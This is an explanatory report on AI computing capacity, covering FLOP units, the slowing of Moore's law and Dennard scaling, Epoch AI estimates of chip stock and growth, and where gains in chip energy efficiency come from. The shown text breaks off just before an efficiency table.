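# Can AI computing power grow another thousandfold? Chip efficiency, factories and electricity after the slowing of Moore's law

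## What a thousandfold increase in computing power means and how to count it

Computing power for artificial intelligence, or compute, is the amount of calculation that computers can do to train and run AI models. Training means adjusting the numbers inside a model until it performs well on data. Running a model means using those numbers to answer a question or carry out a task. Both require enormous numbers of calculations, mostly multiplications and additions. For decades, computers got faster mainly because manufacturers kept shrinking transistors, the electrical switches in a chip. That shrinking has slowed, but AI compute has kept multiplying every year, in large part because companies buy more chips and supply them with more electricity.

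Whether AI computing power can grow another thousandfold depends on how much calculation a chip can do with a given amount of electricity, how many chips factories can make, how much electricity is available to run them, and what all this costs. A numerical answer needs units and a definition of what is being counted, because the same trend can reach "a thousandfold" years earlier or later under different definitions.

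### The units

Chips hold most of the numbers in AI work in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation. One addition or multiplication of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A count of FLOP measures the total calculation in a task, such as training a model, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the capacity of a chip or data centre. The two differ as kilometres differ from kilometres per hour, and writers who use "flops" for both regularly confuse them. A chip that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a full day does about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

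Energy efficiency is the number of operations per joule of electricity (FLOP/J). A watt is one joule per second, so FLOP/J equals FLOP/s per watt. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude.

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors with circuits for the parallel arithmetic of neural networks. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, lists Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. It puts the power draw of one chip at full load at around 1,000 watts. Accelerators differ widely in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated shipments, converts them to H100-equivalents by multiplying the number of chips of each type by that chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's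 H100. The speeds are for 8-bit arithmetic, in which eight binary digits represent each number. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, drew a line through five data points from 1959 to 1964. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, the points showed how many components a chip had when the cost per component was lowest. The number doubled every 12 months, and Moore extended the line to 1975, when it would reach 65,000. In 1975 he lengthened the interval to two years, and people now use "Moore's law" to mean that the number of transistors per chip doubles every two years. Growth began to fall behind that rate around 2000. By 2018 chips had about one-fifteenth as many transistors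 as Moore's law predicted, though the number was still rising.

The popular version of Moore's law mostly leaves out his original condition of minimum cost. Constantin's 2023 essay *The Transistor Cliff* finds that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011, with the 28-nanometre generation of chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports a similar result from Milind Shah of Google, who dates the halt to 2012, when the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production at 28 nanometres. Estimates differ on whether the cost then stayed level or rose slowly. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) describes a long, nearly flat period with marginal improvement, followed by a clear rise at TSMC's newest generations, N2 and A16.

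Computation has kept getting cheaper even as chips have become more expensive. Nvidia's flagship chip cost $5,700 in 2016 and $34,000 in 2022, but Epoch AI calculates that the newer chip performs 17 times as much computation per dollar. The cost of an operation depends on the price of each transistor, how many transistors the operation uses and how often they switch. Designers can get more operations from the same transistors by giving more of the chip to matrix multiplication or by representing each number with fewer bits.

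Dennard scaling describes how a transistor's power use falls as it shrinks. In 1974, Robert Dennard of IBM and colleagues calculated the effect of shrinking every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and reducing its voltage and current by the same factor. Power is voltage times current, so each transistor uses k² times less power. It also takes up k² times less area, which keeps the power per square millimetre constant, and it switches k times faster. If k is 1.4, a chip of the same size and power holds twice as many transistors, each switching 1.4 times as often, so it can do about 2.8 times as many operations per joule.

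This worked as long as engineers could keep lowering the voltage. They had to stop because transistors with a very low threshold voltage leak current even when they are off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls. Clock speeds levelled off around 2005, as Physics Today's *Why we need to reinvent the transistor* (2010) noted, and by 2012 Dennard scaling had almost ended. FLOP/J still rose because smaller transistors take less energy to switch even at the same voltage, and because designs improved. But computations per joule, which had doubled about every 1.6 years for half a century, doubled only about every 2.6 years after 2000.

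The slowing of Moore's law therefore does not determine the future price of an operation, nor does the end of Dennard scaling determine future FLOP/J. Anyone estimating future computing power has to examine those two quantities directly. Physics does limit FLOP/J in conventional chips, but a separate argument shows why.

### Three accounts of the same total

Total computing capacity is commonly calculated by multiplying the watts available by FLOP/J, the area of chips made by FLOP/s per unit of area, or the dollars spent by FLOP/s per dollar. For example, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimated that in March 2025 the AI company xAI's Colossus data centre had 200,000 Nvidia chips, a peak speed of 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, a power requirement of 300 megawatts and a hardware cost of $7 billion. Each chip has a processor die of 8.14 square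 centimetres.

| Account | Quantity | Capacity per unit | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 300 million W | 6.7 × 10¹¹ FLOP/J | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Chip area | 1.63 million cm² | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s per cm² | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |
| Money | $7 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar | 2.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s |

The products agree because they describe the same machine, so a factor from one row must never be multiplied by a factor from another. Suppose a new chip does twice as many operations per second as its predecessor, with the same area, power and price. FLOP/J, FLOP/s per square centimetre and FLOP/s per dollar all double. Multiplying the three gives a factor of eight, but the machine is only twice as fast. A subtler version of the mistake is to multiply a tenfold gain in chip efficiency by a tenfold rise in chip production and a tenfold rise in budgets, and get a thousand. If each chip draws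 the same power and costs the same as before, the larger budget only pays for the extra chips, and the true gain is a hundredfold.

Growth rates can be double-counted in the same way. Pilz and colleagues found that the speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. They split this into annual growth of 1.6-fold in the number of chips and 1.6-fold in speed per chip. Over the same period, power grew 2.0-fold a year and performance per watt 1.34-fold, while cost grew 1.9-fold, which implies that speed per dollar grew about 1.3-fold. Each pair multiplies to roughly 2.5 (the power pair gives 2.7 because each trend was fitted separately), so all three pairs describe the same growth. Multiplying all six rates would count that growth three times and give 17-fold a year.

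The right way to combine the accounts is to calculate each one in full and take the smallest result. If electricity allowed 400 times the present compute, factories 900 times and budgets 250 times, compute could grow 250-fold.

Any estimate that multiplies power by efficiency must measure both for the same equipment. Epoch AI's chip database multiplies each chip's rated power by the number sold, but Epoch AI warns that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, because servers, networking and cooling also need electricity. For its estimate of the power needed by all AI chips, Epoch AI uses a multiplier of 2.5. An H100, rated at 700 watts, reaches about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J on its own, twice the figure for Colossus as a whole. Multiplying the gigawatts a grid can deliver by the efficiency of a bare chip therefore overestimates computing power by a factor of two or more.

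### Choices that change the answer

The installed stock is all the computing capacity in place at a given date, and yearly sales are the capacity added in a year. While sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the stock equals about 1.7 times the latest year's sales (1 + 0.4 + 0.16 and so on), and both grow at the same rate. If sales then level off and chips last five years, the stock keeps growing until it equals five years' sales. A thousand times the present stock is about 1,700 times present yearly sales, so factories could sustain it with yearly sales about 330 times the present level, a third of what a thousandfold increase in sales would require.

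Estimates of the stock are approximate. Epoch AI counts chips that are ready for installation, including some not yet running, and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. It expects retirements to matter little, which is reasonable while the stock is growing fast but would not be if it had stopped growing. When the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the last two years of sales make up 84% of everything ever sold.

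Many discussions of AI progress are about the largest training run, not the world's total computing power. Constantin calculates a run's compute by multiplying training time, the number of chips, peak speed per chip and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. At 40% utilisation, all of Colossus would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. The compute used in a run can grow faster than the world's stock for a while if a developer trains for longer or uses a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that training compute has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the capacity sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year. At those rates, a thousandfold increase takes 4.3 years for training runs and 7.5 years for sales. Training compute can't outgrow the stock indefinitely, because no run can use more than all the chips there are. But Epoch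 AI also judges that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier AI (developing and running the most capable models), so the largest runs could still take a larger share.

Computing power can be counted as the chips' peak speed or as the speed they achieve in use, and utilisation is the achieved speed as a share of the peak. Pilz and colleagues assume 40% for large training runs, and Constantin gives a range of 30 to 75%. Constant utilisation doesn't affect the growth factor, and even a rise from 40% to 100% would add only a one-off factor of 2.5. The distinction between peak and achieved speed matters more for running models, where memory and the links between chips often limit how fast the chips can calculate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute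 grew 2.6-fold. If these rates continued, the first would give a thousandfold increase in 4.5 years and the second in 7.2, though one year's data is a weak basis for extrapolation.

The count also depends on the number format. FP16, FP8 and FP4 use 16, 8 and 4 bits for each number, and as a rough rule halving the bits doubles a chip's speed, so moving from FP16 to FP4 multiplies the count of operations by four. This is a real gain if models work as well with the less precise numbers, but Epoch AI sees little or no room to go below today's 8 or 4 bits. Comparisons that mix formats can mislead badly. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimated that if no chips were exported or smuggled to China, US compute produced in 2026 would be 21 to 49 times China's, depending on whether the calculation used the FP4 or the FP8 speed of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. One remedy, which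 Epoch AI uses in its study of chip prices, is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits, so that a chip that doubles its speed by halving its bits shows no gain.

Better algorithms let a model reach the same performance with less calculation. Effective compute includes this gain by multiplying raw compute by the improvement in algorithms. If a new training method needs half as many operations as the old one, effective compute doubles on the same chips. These two factors can be multiplied, unlike those from different accounts, because algorithmic efficiency does not depend on the hardware, as *Transformative AI and Compute* points out. Including algorithms considerably shortens the time needed for a thousandfold increase. If raw compute grew 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improved, say, 3-fold a year, effective compute would grow a thousandfold in 3.4 years.

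The world's installed stock of AI compute is the most useful quantity for judging how far chips, factories and power supplies can go. The size of a training run also depends on how one company divides up its chips, and effective compute also depends on discoveries in software. This report counts the stock in H100-equivalents, based on peak speed at 8-bit precision. A thousandfold increase means a thousand H100-equivalents installed for every one installed at the end of 2026.

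### How long a thousandfold takes

A quantity that multiplies by g every year grows a thousandfold in 3 / log₁₀ g years, where log₁₀ g is the growth rate in orders of magnitude per year.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to a thousandfold | Date, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 6 months | 0.60 | 5.0 | end of 2031 |
| 2.5 times | 9 months | 0.40 | 7.5 | mid-2034 |
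| 1.5 times | 21 months | 0.18 | 17 | about the end of 2043 |
| 1.28 times | 34 months | 0.11 | 28 | end of 2054 |

All four rates correspond to observed trends. Pilz and colleagues find that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, while the capacity of newly sold chips has recently grown 2.5-fold a year. The rate of 1.5 is close to the yearly gain in performance per dollar since 2023, which Epoch AI puts at 49%, with a 90% interval of 36 to 66%. The capacity sold each year would grow at roughly this rate if buyers' spending stayed constant. A thousandfold increase would then take about 17 years, or between 14 and 22 across Epoch AI's interval. The lowest rate, 1.28, is the yearly gain in the speed of AI chips in 32-bit arithmetic. Capacity sold would grow at about this rate if buyers bought the same number of chips each year and the number format stayed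 fixed.

This result depends on the growth rate staying constant. At 2.5-fold a year, the stock after half the time is only 32 times its starting level, so nearly all the building happens in the second half, when any shortage of factories or electricity would be most severe. If growth ran at 2.5-fold a year for four years and then dropped to 1.5-fold, the stock would first grow 39-fold, and the remaining 26-fold increase would take another eight years. The stock would then reach a thousand times its starting level at the end of 2038 instead of in mid-2034.

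## How much AI computing capacity exists and how fast it is growing

By the end of 2026, the world will have roughly 50 million H100-equivalents of AI computing capacity. At full load, the chips need about 25 gigawatts (GW), and the data centres that house them need about 50 GW. No official count exists, so these estimates rely almost entirely on Epoch AI's work, which starts from the accounts of companies that sell chips.

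### Estimating chip sales from company accounts

Nvidia reports its revenue from AI computing every quarter but seldom says how many chips it has sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how to estimate chip sales from that revenue. Epoch AI divides each quarter's revenue among Nvidia's chip models, based on what the company tells investors about sales, and then divides each model's share by its estimated average price. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, for example, Nvidia's computing revenue was $102 billion. About 80% came from the H100 and H200, the Hopper generation, at around $28,000 a chip, which implies 2.9 million chips. Epoch AI's full model also accounts for income from software and cloud services, and its quarterly estimates for 2024 add up to 2.7 million.

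Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model estimates 4.3 million and 2.5 million. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so if Huang's round numbers are exact, the model underestimated these shipments by about 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or some 5% of the world total at the time.

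The evidence for chipmakers other than Nvidia is weaker. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which oversees their production, and estimates their price from manufacturing costs and Broadcom's profit margin. For Amazon, it uses one company disclosure, the size of known data centres and analysts' reports. For Huawei, it relies on analysts alone. Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. Nvidia accounts for about two-thirds of world capacity, so most of the total comes from the best-supported figures.

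Epoch AI also tracks individual sites through satellite images and building permits. Its *AI data centers* covered 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. This tracking ties much of the estimated stock to particular buildings, but it can't confirm the world total, because the 44% is calculated from an estimate of that total.

### The stock at the end of 2026

In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that the stock of AI chips exceeded 15 million H100-equivalents and would draw over 10 GW. By May, the estimate of sales through the end of 2025 was about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). About 16 million of these were in operation if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six.

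If sales grew 2.5-fold in 2026, two simple calculations put the stock at about 53 million or 49 million H100-equivalents at the end of that year. The first uses annual sales. Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025, which implies sales of about 13 million that year, so 2026 sales would add 33 million. The second starts from the last quarter of 2025, when sales were about 4 million. Growth of 2.5-fold a year makes each quarter's sales 26% higher than the last, so the four quarters of 2026 would add 29 million. If sales grew 2-fold or 3-fold, the first method would give a total of 47 or 60 million.

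Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, which is consistent with this range. That would be 25% of the 8 million that the second method gives for all makers in the same period, a plausible share for the second-largest supplier.

Estimating power takes another step because newer chips use less electricity per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, draws 400 watts and counts as 0.32 H100-equivalents, which works out to about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI reports that the B200, a Blackwell chip, does roughly three times as much computation per watt, which lowers the figure to about 420 watts. At that rate, the roughly 30 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 need about 13 GW, and those sold earlier need about 12 GW, for a total of 25 GW. Doubling this to cover the rest of the data centre gives 50 GW, and a multiplier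 of 2.5 would give just over 60 GW.

| | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | A thousandfold increase at unchanged efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents delivered | 20 million | 50 million | 50 billion |
| Peak 8-bit speed (FLOP/s) | 4 × 10²² | 1 × 10²³ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| Power of the chips | 12 GW | 25 GW | 25,000 GW |
| Power of the data centres | 25 GW | 50 GW | 50,000 GW |

If installation takes three months, about 40 million of the 50 million delivered would be running at the end of 2026. The number running grows as fast as the number delivered, as long as the delay and the growth rate stay the same.

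The baseline could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.2, and perhaps by 1.5. At 2.5-fold growth a year, even the larger error equals about five months of growth. An error in the growth rate matters more because it compounds.

### Why the growth rate fell from 3.3 to 2.5

The 2.5-fold rate comes from an October 2026 analysis by Epoch AI and covers sales since 2024. In January, Epoch AI published a rate of 3.3-fold a year since 2022, a doubling every seven months. *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* quotes Epoch AI's analysis (Emberson), and the quotation shows that both rates describe quarterly sales. The different periods therefore explain the gap.

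In 2023 quarterly sales grew roughly 6-fold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. One year of 6-fold growth followed by two of 2.5-fold growth gives a 37-fold increase, which averages 3.3-fold a year. The January rate described those three years fairly well but was a poor guide to the next one. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 for that rate, which excludes the 2.5-fold growth of the last two years. Such an interval reflects how well a single trend fits past data and doesn't allow for the trend changing.

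Data from a longer period also support the lower rate. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew about 2.3-fold a year from 2019, so 2023 looks like the exception. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the apparent slowdown is not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia has begun shipping its next generation, Rubin, but had recorded no revenue from it by the end of July 2026.

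### More chips and faster chips

The performance of a single AI chip has risen about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If total capacity sold grows 2.5-fold a year, the number of chips sold must also grow about 1.6-fold a year. Chip performance and chip numbers would then contribute about equally to growth, as they did for the leading supercomputers that Pilz and colleagues studied.

Over shorter periods the split is much less even. Based on Epoch AI's quarterly estimates, the capacity Nvidia sold grew 5.8-fold between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023. Nvidia sold 2.7 times as many chips, and the average chip was 2.2 times as fast because the H100 was replacing the A100. Between the third quarter of 2023 and the third quarter of 2024, capacity grew 2.4-fold. All of that growth came from selling 2.7 times as many chips, as the average chip became 9% slower. Nvidia had no new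 generation to sell in volume, and a quarter of its chips were H20s, a model with reduced performance for the Chinese market.

A jump or stall in average chip speed in a single year is therefore a poor guide to the long-run trend, and estimates should average over at least one full chip generation. The same applies to Google's chips. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the combined capacity of the chips shipped doubled because Google was moving to a more powerful model.

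### The largest data centres and the leading AI companies

Figures for a single site or company often grow faster than the world total. The record for computing capacity in one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. The record began at 80,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI projected that it would reach 1.1 million in July 2026 at Colossus 2, a Tennessee site owned by SpaceX, which now also owns xAI. That is about 2% of the world's stock at the end of 2026. The record for power in one data centre has doubled every ten months, or 2.3-fold a year. Dividing 3.3 by 2.3 implies that computing capacity per unit of power grows 1.4-fold a year, in line with the 40% annual gain that Epoch AI finds for leading chips.

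According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic's spending on compute has risen 4-fold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, while OpenAI's has risen 3-fold a year. But spending is an imperfect measure of capacity, because the price of compute changes. OpenAI has disclosed that the data centres it uses had a power capacity of 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. From these figures, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew 17-fold in two years. Power capacity grew about 10-fold, and the rest of the increase came from more efficient chips.

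The same analysis estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used in December 2025. The shares below are out of the 16 million H100-equivalents running at the time, assuming installation takes three months.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% interval | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
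| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

On this count, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 22% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI gives a range of 20 to 30%, mainly because nobody knows exactly how many of the chips sold were running. The rest served smaller AI developers, cloud customers and social media recommendation systems, among other uses. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the compute they use.

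A developer's compute, like the compute used in the largest training runs, can grow faster than the world's stock for a while if it takes up a larger share of that stock. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's stock.

A developer's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the developer has all of it. If the developer's compute multiplies by *a* each year and the world's by *w*, a starting share *s* reaches 100% after log(1/*s*) / log(*a*/*w*) years. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 18% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute grew 4-fold a year and the world's 2.5-fold, they would have half of the total by early 2028 and all of it by the middle of 2029. Their growth would have to slow sooner, since other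 users would keep some of the compute.

Raising the two companies' share of the world's AI compute from 18% to 100% would multiply their compute by only 5.5. For a thousandfold increase, the world's stock would still have to grow about 180-fold. Once their share is large, their compute can keep growing 4-fold a year only if the whole industry's does, and Epoch AI calculates that this would require AI investment to more than double every year.

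### Capacity to run AI agents

H100-equivalents measure how fast chips can do arithmetic, but running a model also depends on how fast they can fetch data from memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) uses the example of Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The model first processes all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the user's request in parallel. Arithmetic speed limits this stage. The model then writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chips must fetch the weights from memory again, along with stored data about the text so far.

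The weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips can move 576 terabytes a second, so fetching the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Many users can share one fetch. For requests of 8,000 tokens with answers of 1,000, memory speed is the limit until the rack is serving about 870 users at once, after which arithmetic speed is the limit. These figures are theoretical. When Epoch AI compared its model with 111 real tests, the chips achieved about 65% of rated arithmetic speed but only 30% of rated memory speed, partly because communication between chips also takes time.

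The same chips, with the same FLOP/s, produce far fewer tokens a second when requests are longer. Epoch AI estimates that the Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce 20 billion tokens a second in answer to requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million in answer to requests of 128,000 tokens, a length it uses to represent work by AI agents.

In November 2026 Epoch AI introduced its Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by their memory and the connections between chips as well as by FLOP/s. On this index, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold a year, compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit compute measured in FLOP/s. FLOP/s alone therefore understated yearly growth in capacity for this kind of work by a factor of 1.8.

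FLOP/s is still the better unit for measuring a thousandfold increase. The index depends on the type of work, and gains from better memory can't outpace gains in arithmetic indefinitely. Once chips can fetch data fast enough, arithmetic speed becomes the limit again, so the slower-growing of the two limits long-term growth. Epoch AI makes the same point about its estimates from May 2026, in which the world's memory bandwidth was growing 4.1-fold a year and its compute 3.4-fold.

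### Signs of a shortage

Demand for compute appears to have grown faster than supply in 2026. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed, both at Google and across all providers, was growing about 10-fold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing 3.4-fold. The comparison is rough because token counts don't reflect model size, and a small model needs far less compute per token than a large one. The estimates of total demand and capacity overlap, with potential demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second and capacity at 500 million to 20 billion.

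Prices are more direct evidence. The cost of renting an AI chip by the hour normally falls as newer chips arrive, but it rose about 30% between the start of 2026 and May. Leaders of most major AI companies have also said publicly that they want more chips than they can buy.

If buyers would have bought more than manufacturers could supply, then the pace at which manufacturers could expand production limited sales growth to 2.5-fold, and memory was probably the tightest constraint in late 2025. In that case, sales would grow faster if factories expanded faster, for as long as buyers could pay. Growth would slow if demand fell, even if factories could make more.

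## Where past gains in chip efficiency came from and which can be repeated

Computers have done more and more calculation per joule since the 1940s, but some of the gains came from changes that designers can make only once. For example, cutting numbers from 32 bits to 4 greatly increased the speed of AI chips, and few bits are left to cut. A forecast should therefore split the past gain into its sources and extend only those that can recur, rather than extend the whole trend.

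### Koomey's law and the trend in AI chips

Koomey's law is the observation that computations per joule double about every 1.57 years. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) trace the improvement from about 100 joules per operation in the 1940s to the picojoule range (trillionths of a joule) in modern accelerators. Efficiency has risen more than a trillionfold, though more slowly since 2000.

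Estimates of how fast AI accelerators are becoming more energy-efficient differ. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of two years. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *Trends in machine learning hardware*, gives 3.0 years for GPUs used in machine learning. Epoch AI's current overview gives both growth of 40% a year and a doubling time of 2.7 years. These figures are inconsistent, since growth of 40% a year doubles efficiency in 2.1 years, while a doubling time of 2.7 years means growth of 29% a year.

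| Trend in FLOP/J or computations per joule | Doubling time | Growth per year | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koomey's law, original rate | 1.57 years | 56% | 83-fold |
| Koomey's law, after 2000 | 2.6 years | 31% | 14-fold |
| Leading AI chips, 2024 estimate | 2.1 years | 40% | 29-fold |
| Machine-learning GPUs, earlier estimate | 3.0 years | 26% | 10-fold |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.4 years | 34% | 19-fold |

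The choice between the two estimates for AI chips changes a ten-year forecast by a factor of three, and the choice of number formats can change it even more. Epoch AI finds that speed per chip has grown 36% a year in 16-bit arithmetic, but about 60% a year when the measure includes gains from shorter formats and specialised circuits in newer chips.

### Nvidia's breakdown of a thousandfold gain

Nvidia's K20X chip, from 2012, could do 3.94 trillion operations a second, and its H100, from 2022, can do about 4,000 trillion. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), by Nvidia's chief scientist, splits this thousandfold gain into four factors. The trend is popularly called Huang's law, after the company's chief executive. *Heeding Huang's Law* (Merritt), an article on Nvidia's blog, traces the name to the magazine IEEE Spectrum. *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* (Dally, 2026), a lecture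 in Singapore, extends the comparison to the Blackwell generation and a gain of 5,000-fold.

| Source of the gain in speed per chip | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 |
| Instructions that do more arithmetic at once | 12.5 | about 13 |
| Smaller transistors | 2.5 | 3 |
| Skipped zeros | 2 | 2 |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 5,000 |

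The lecture gives no factor for instructions. Dividing 5,000 by the other factors leaves about 13.

The gain in FLOP/J is smaller than the gain in speed because newer chips also draw more power. Nvidia rated the K20X at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so a thousandfold gain in speed is about a 340-fold gain per joule. That figure counts multiplications by zero that the H100 skips. Without them, the gain is about 170-fold. Nvidia's breakdown has no row for extra power, so at least one of its factors must include some of the effect of that power. The breakdown is a good guide to which changes mattered most, but its factors are too rough to extrapolate one by one.

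### Shorter number formats

Multiplying two n-bit whole numbers takes about n² small steps, because every bit of one must be combined with every bit of the other. Halving the number of bits therefore cuts the energy of a multiplication to about a quarter. In Dally's figures for chips of the 45-nanometre generation, a 32-bit multiplication takes 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one takes 0.2. The energy used by additions and data transfers falls only in proportion to the number of bits, so the gain for a whole chip is smaller. In Nvidia's breakdown, the steps from 32 to 16 bits and from 16 to 8 each contributed a factor of about four, while the step from 8 to 4 contributed only a factor of two.

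Four bits can represent only 16 values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, packs them into the range where most numbers lie and cuts off the rare large numbers. Chips used to space the values evenly, far enough apart to cover the largest number in a set. According to Dally's lecture, the change makes 4 bits almost as accurate as 6. NVFP4 also gives every group of 16 numbers its own 8-bit scale factor, which adds half a bit per number, for a total of 4.5 bits.

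Dally expects future chips to go well below 4 bits and notes that some coding schemes average less than one bit per symbol. Epoch AI sees little or no room left to reduce the number of bits. The evidence is better for compressing a model's stored weights than for doing all its arithmetic in fewer bits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes a method that reduces weights to 3 or 4 bits with minimal loss of accuracy. Activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of a model to the next, are harder to compress. In large models they include outliers about a hundred times the usual size, which are hard to represent alongside ordinary values in a short format.

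Even if 1-bit arithmetic worked, moving to it from 4-bit would take only two more halvings and raise rated speed about fourfold. This would not increase a count of H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision.

### Matrix instructions and skipped zeros

A processor spends energy fetching and decoding each instruction and fetching the numbers it applies to. Dally puts this overhead at about 30 picojoules per instruction for 45-nanometre chips. A single 16-bit multiplication and addition takes only 1.5 picojoules, so 95% of the energy goes on overhead.

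In 2017 Nvidia added an instruction that multiplies two 4-by-4 matrices and adds the result to a third. It performs 128 operations, using 110 picojoules for arithmetic and the same 30 picojoules for overhead. The energy per operation falls from 15.8 picojoules to 1.1, a factor of 14, close to the 12.5 in Nvidia's breakdown. Overhead on current GPUs is about 11%. Removing it would improve efficiency by only about 12%, so this source of gains is nearly exhausted.

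Sparsity means that many of a model's weights are zero or close enough to zero to ignore. Nvidia's chips since the A100 can skip zero weights if they follow a fixed pattern of two in every four. The developer sets those weights to zero and retrains the model so that the others compensate. The chip then stores only the nonzero weights and their positions, and does half the multiplications. Makers often count the skipped operations in a chip's rated speed. Katti and colleagues, for example, give the H100 an efficiency of 5.65 × 10¹² operations per joule, which includes skipped operations, but the figure is only 2.8 × 10¹² for a model without this pattern in its weights.

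Sparsity could give another factor of two if models could tolerate a pattern with only one nonzero weight in four. Irregular patterns allow developers to remove more weights, but finding and sorting the remaining numbers takes energy. Dally describes an experimental chip, SCNN, that multiplied only nonzero numbers but failed because scattering the results across its memory took too much energy.

### Smaller transistors, larger packages and better cooling

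Nvidia moved from 28-nanometre manufacturing in 2012 to 4-nanometre manufacturing for Blackwell 12 years later. These names no longer describe any actual dimension, so the sevenfold drop from 28 to 4 does not mean a sevenfold reduction in size. According to Dally, the spacing of the wires shrank slightly less than threefold, and performance per watt improved threefold, or about 10% a year.

This gain can be repeated, but it may be getting smaller. *Defying Moore*, an article on chip economics, estimates that power fell by 57% between the 12- and 5-nanometre generations and did not fall between 5 and 3 nanometres. Dally also expects diminishing returns from manufacturing and a larger share of progress from chip design.

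Blackwell's second die doubles the speed of what Nvidia sells as one GPU, but it also doubles the silicon and increases power use. Better cooling lets a chip draw more electricity, from 700 watts for the H100 to 1,000 for the B200 and roughly 2,000 for Rubin. Makers can repeat both changes, and both are useful when a data centre needs fast chips close together. Neither raises FLOP/J directly, although short links between dies use somewhat less energy than longer ones. A forecast that multiplies available electricity by FLOP/J should leave both out.

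### The efficiency of current chips

A chip's peak FLOP/J is its rated speed divided by its rated power. The table gives speeds in PFLOP/s (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) and doesn't count operations that the chip skips because a value is zero.

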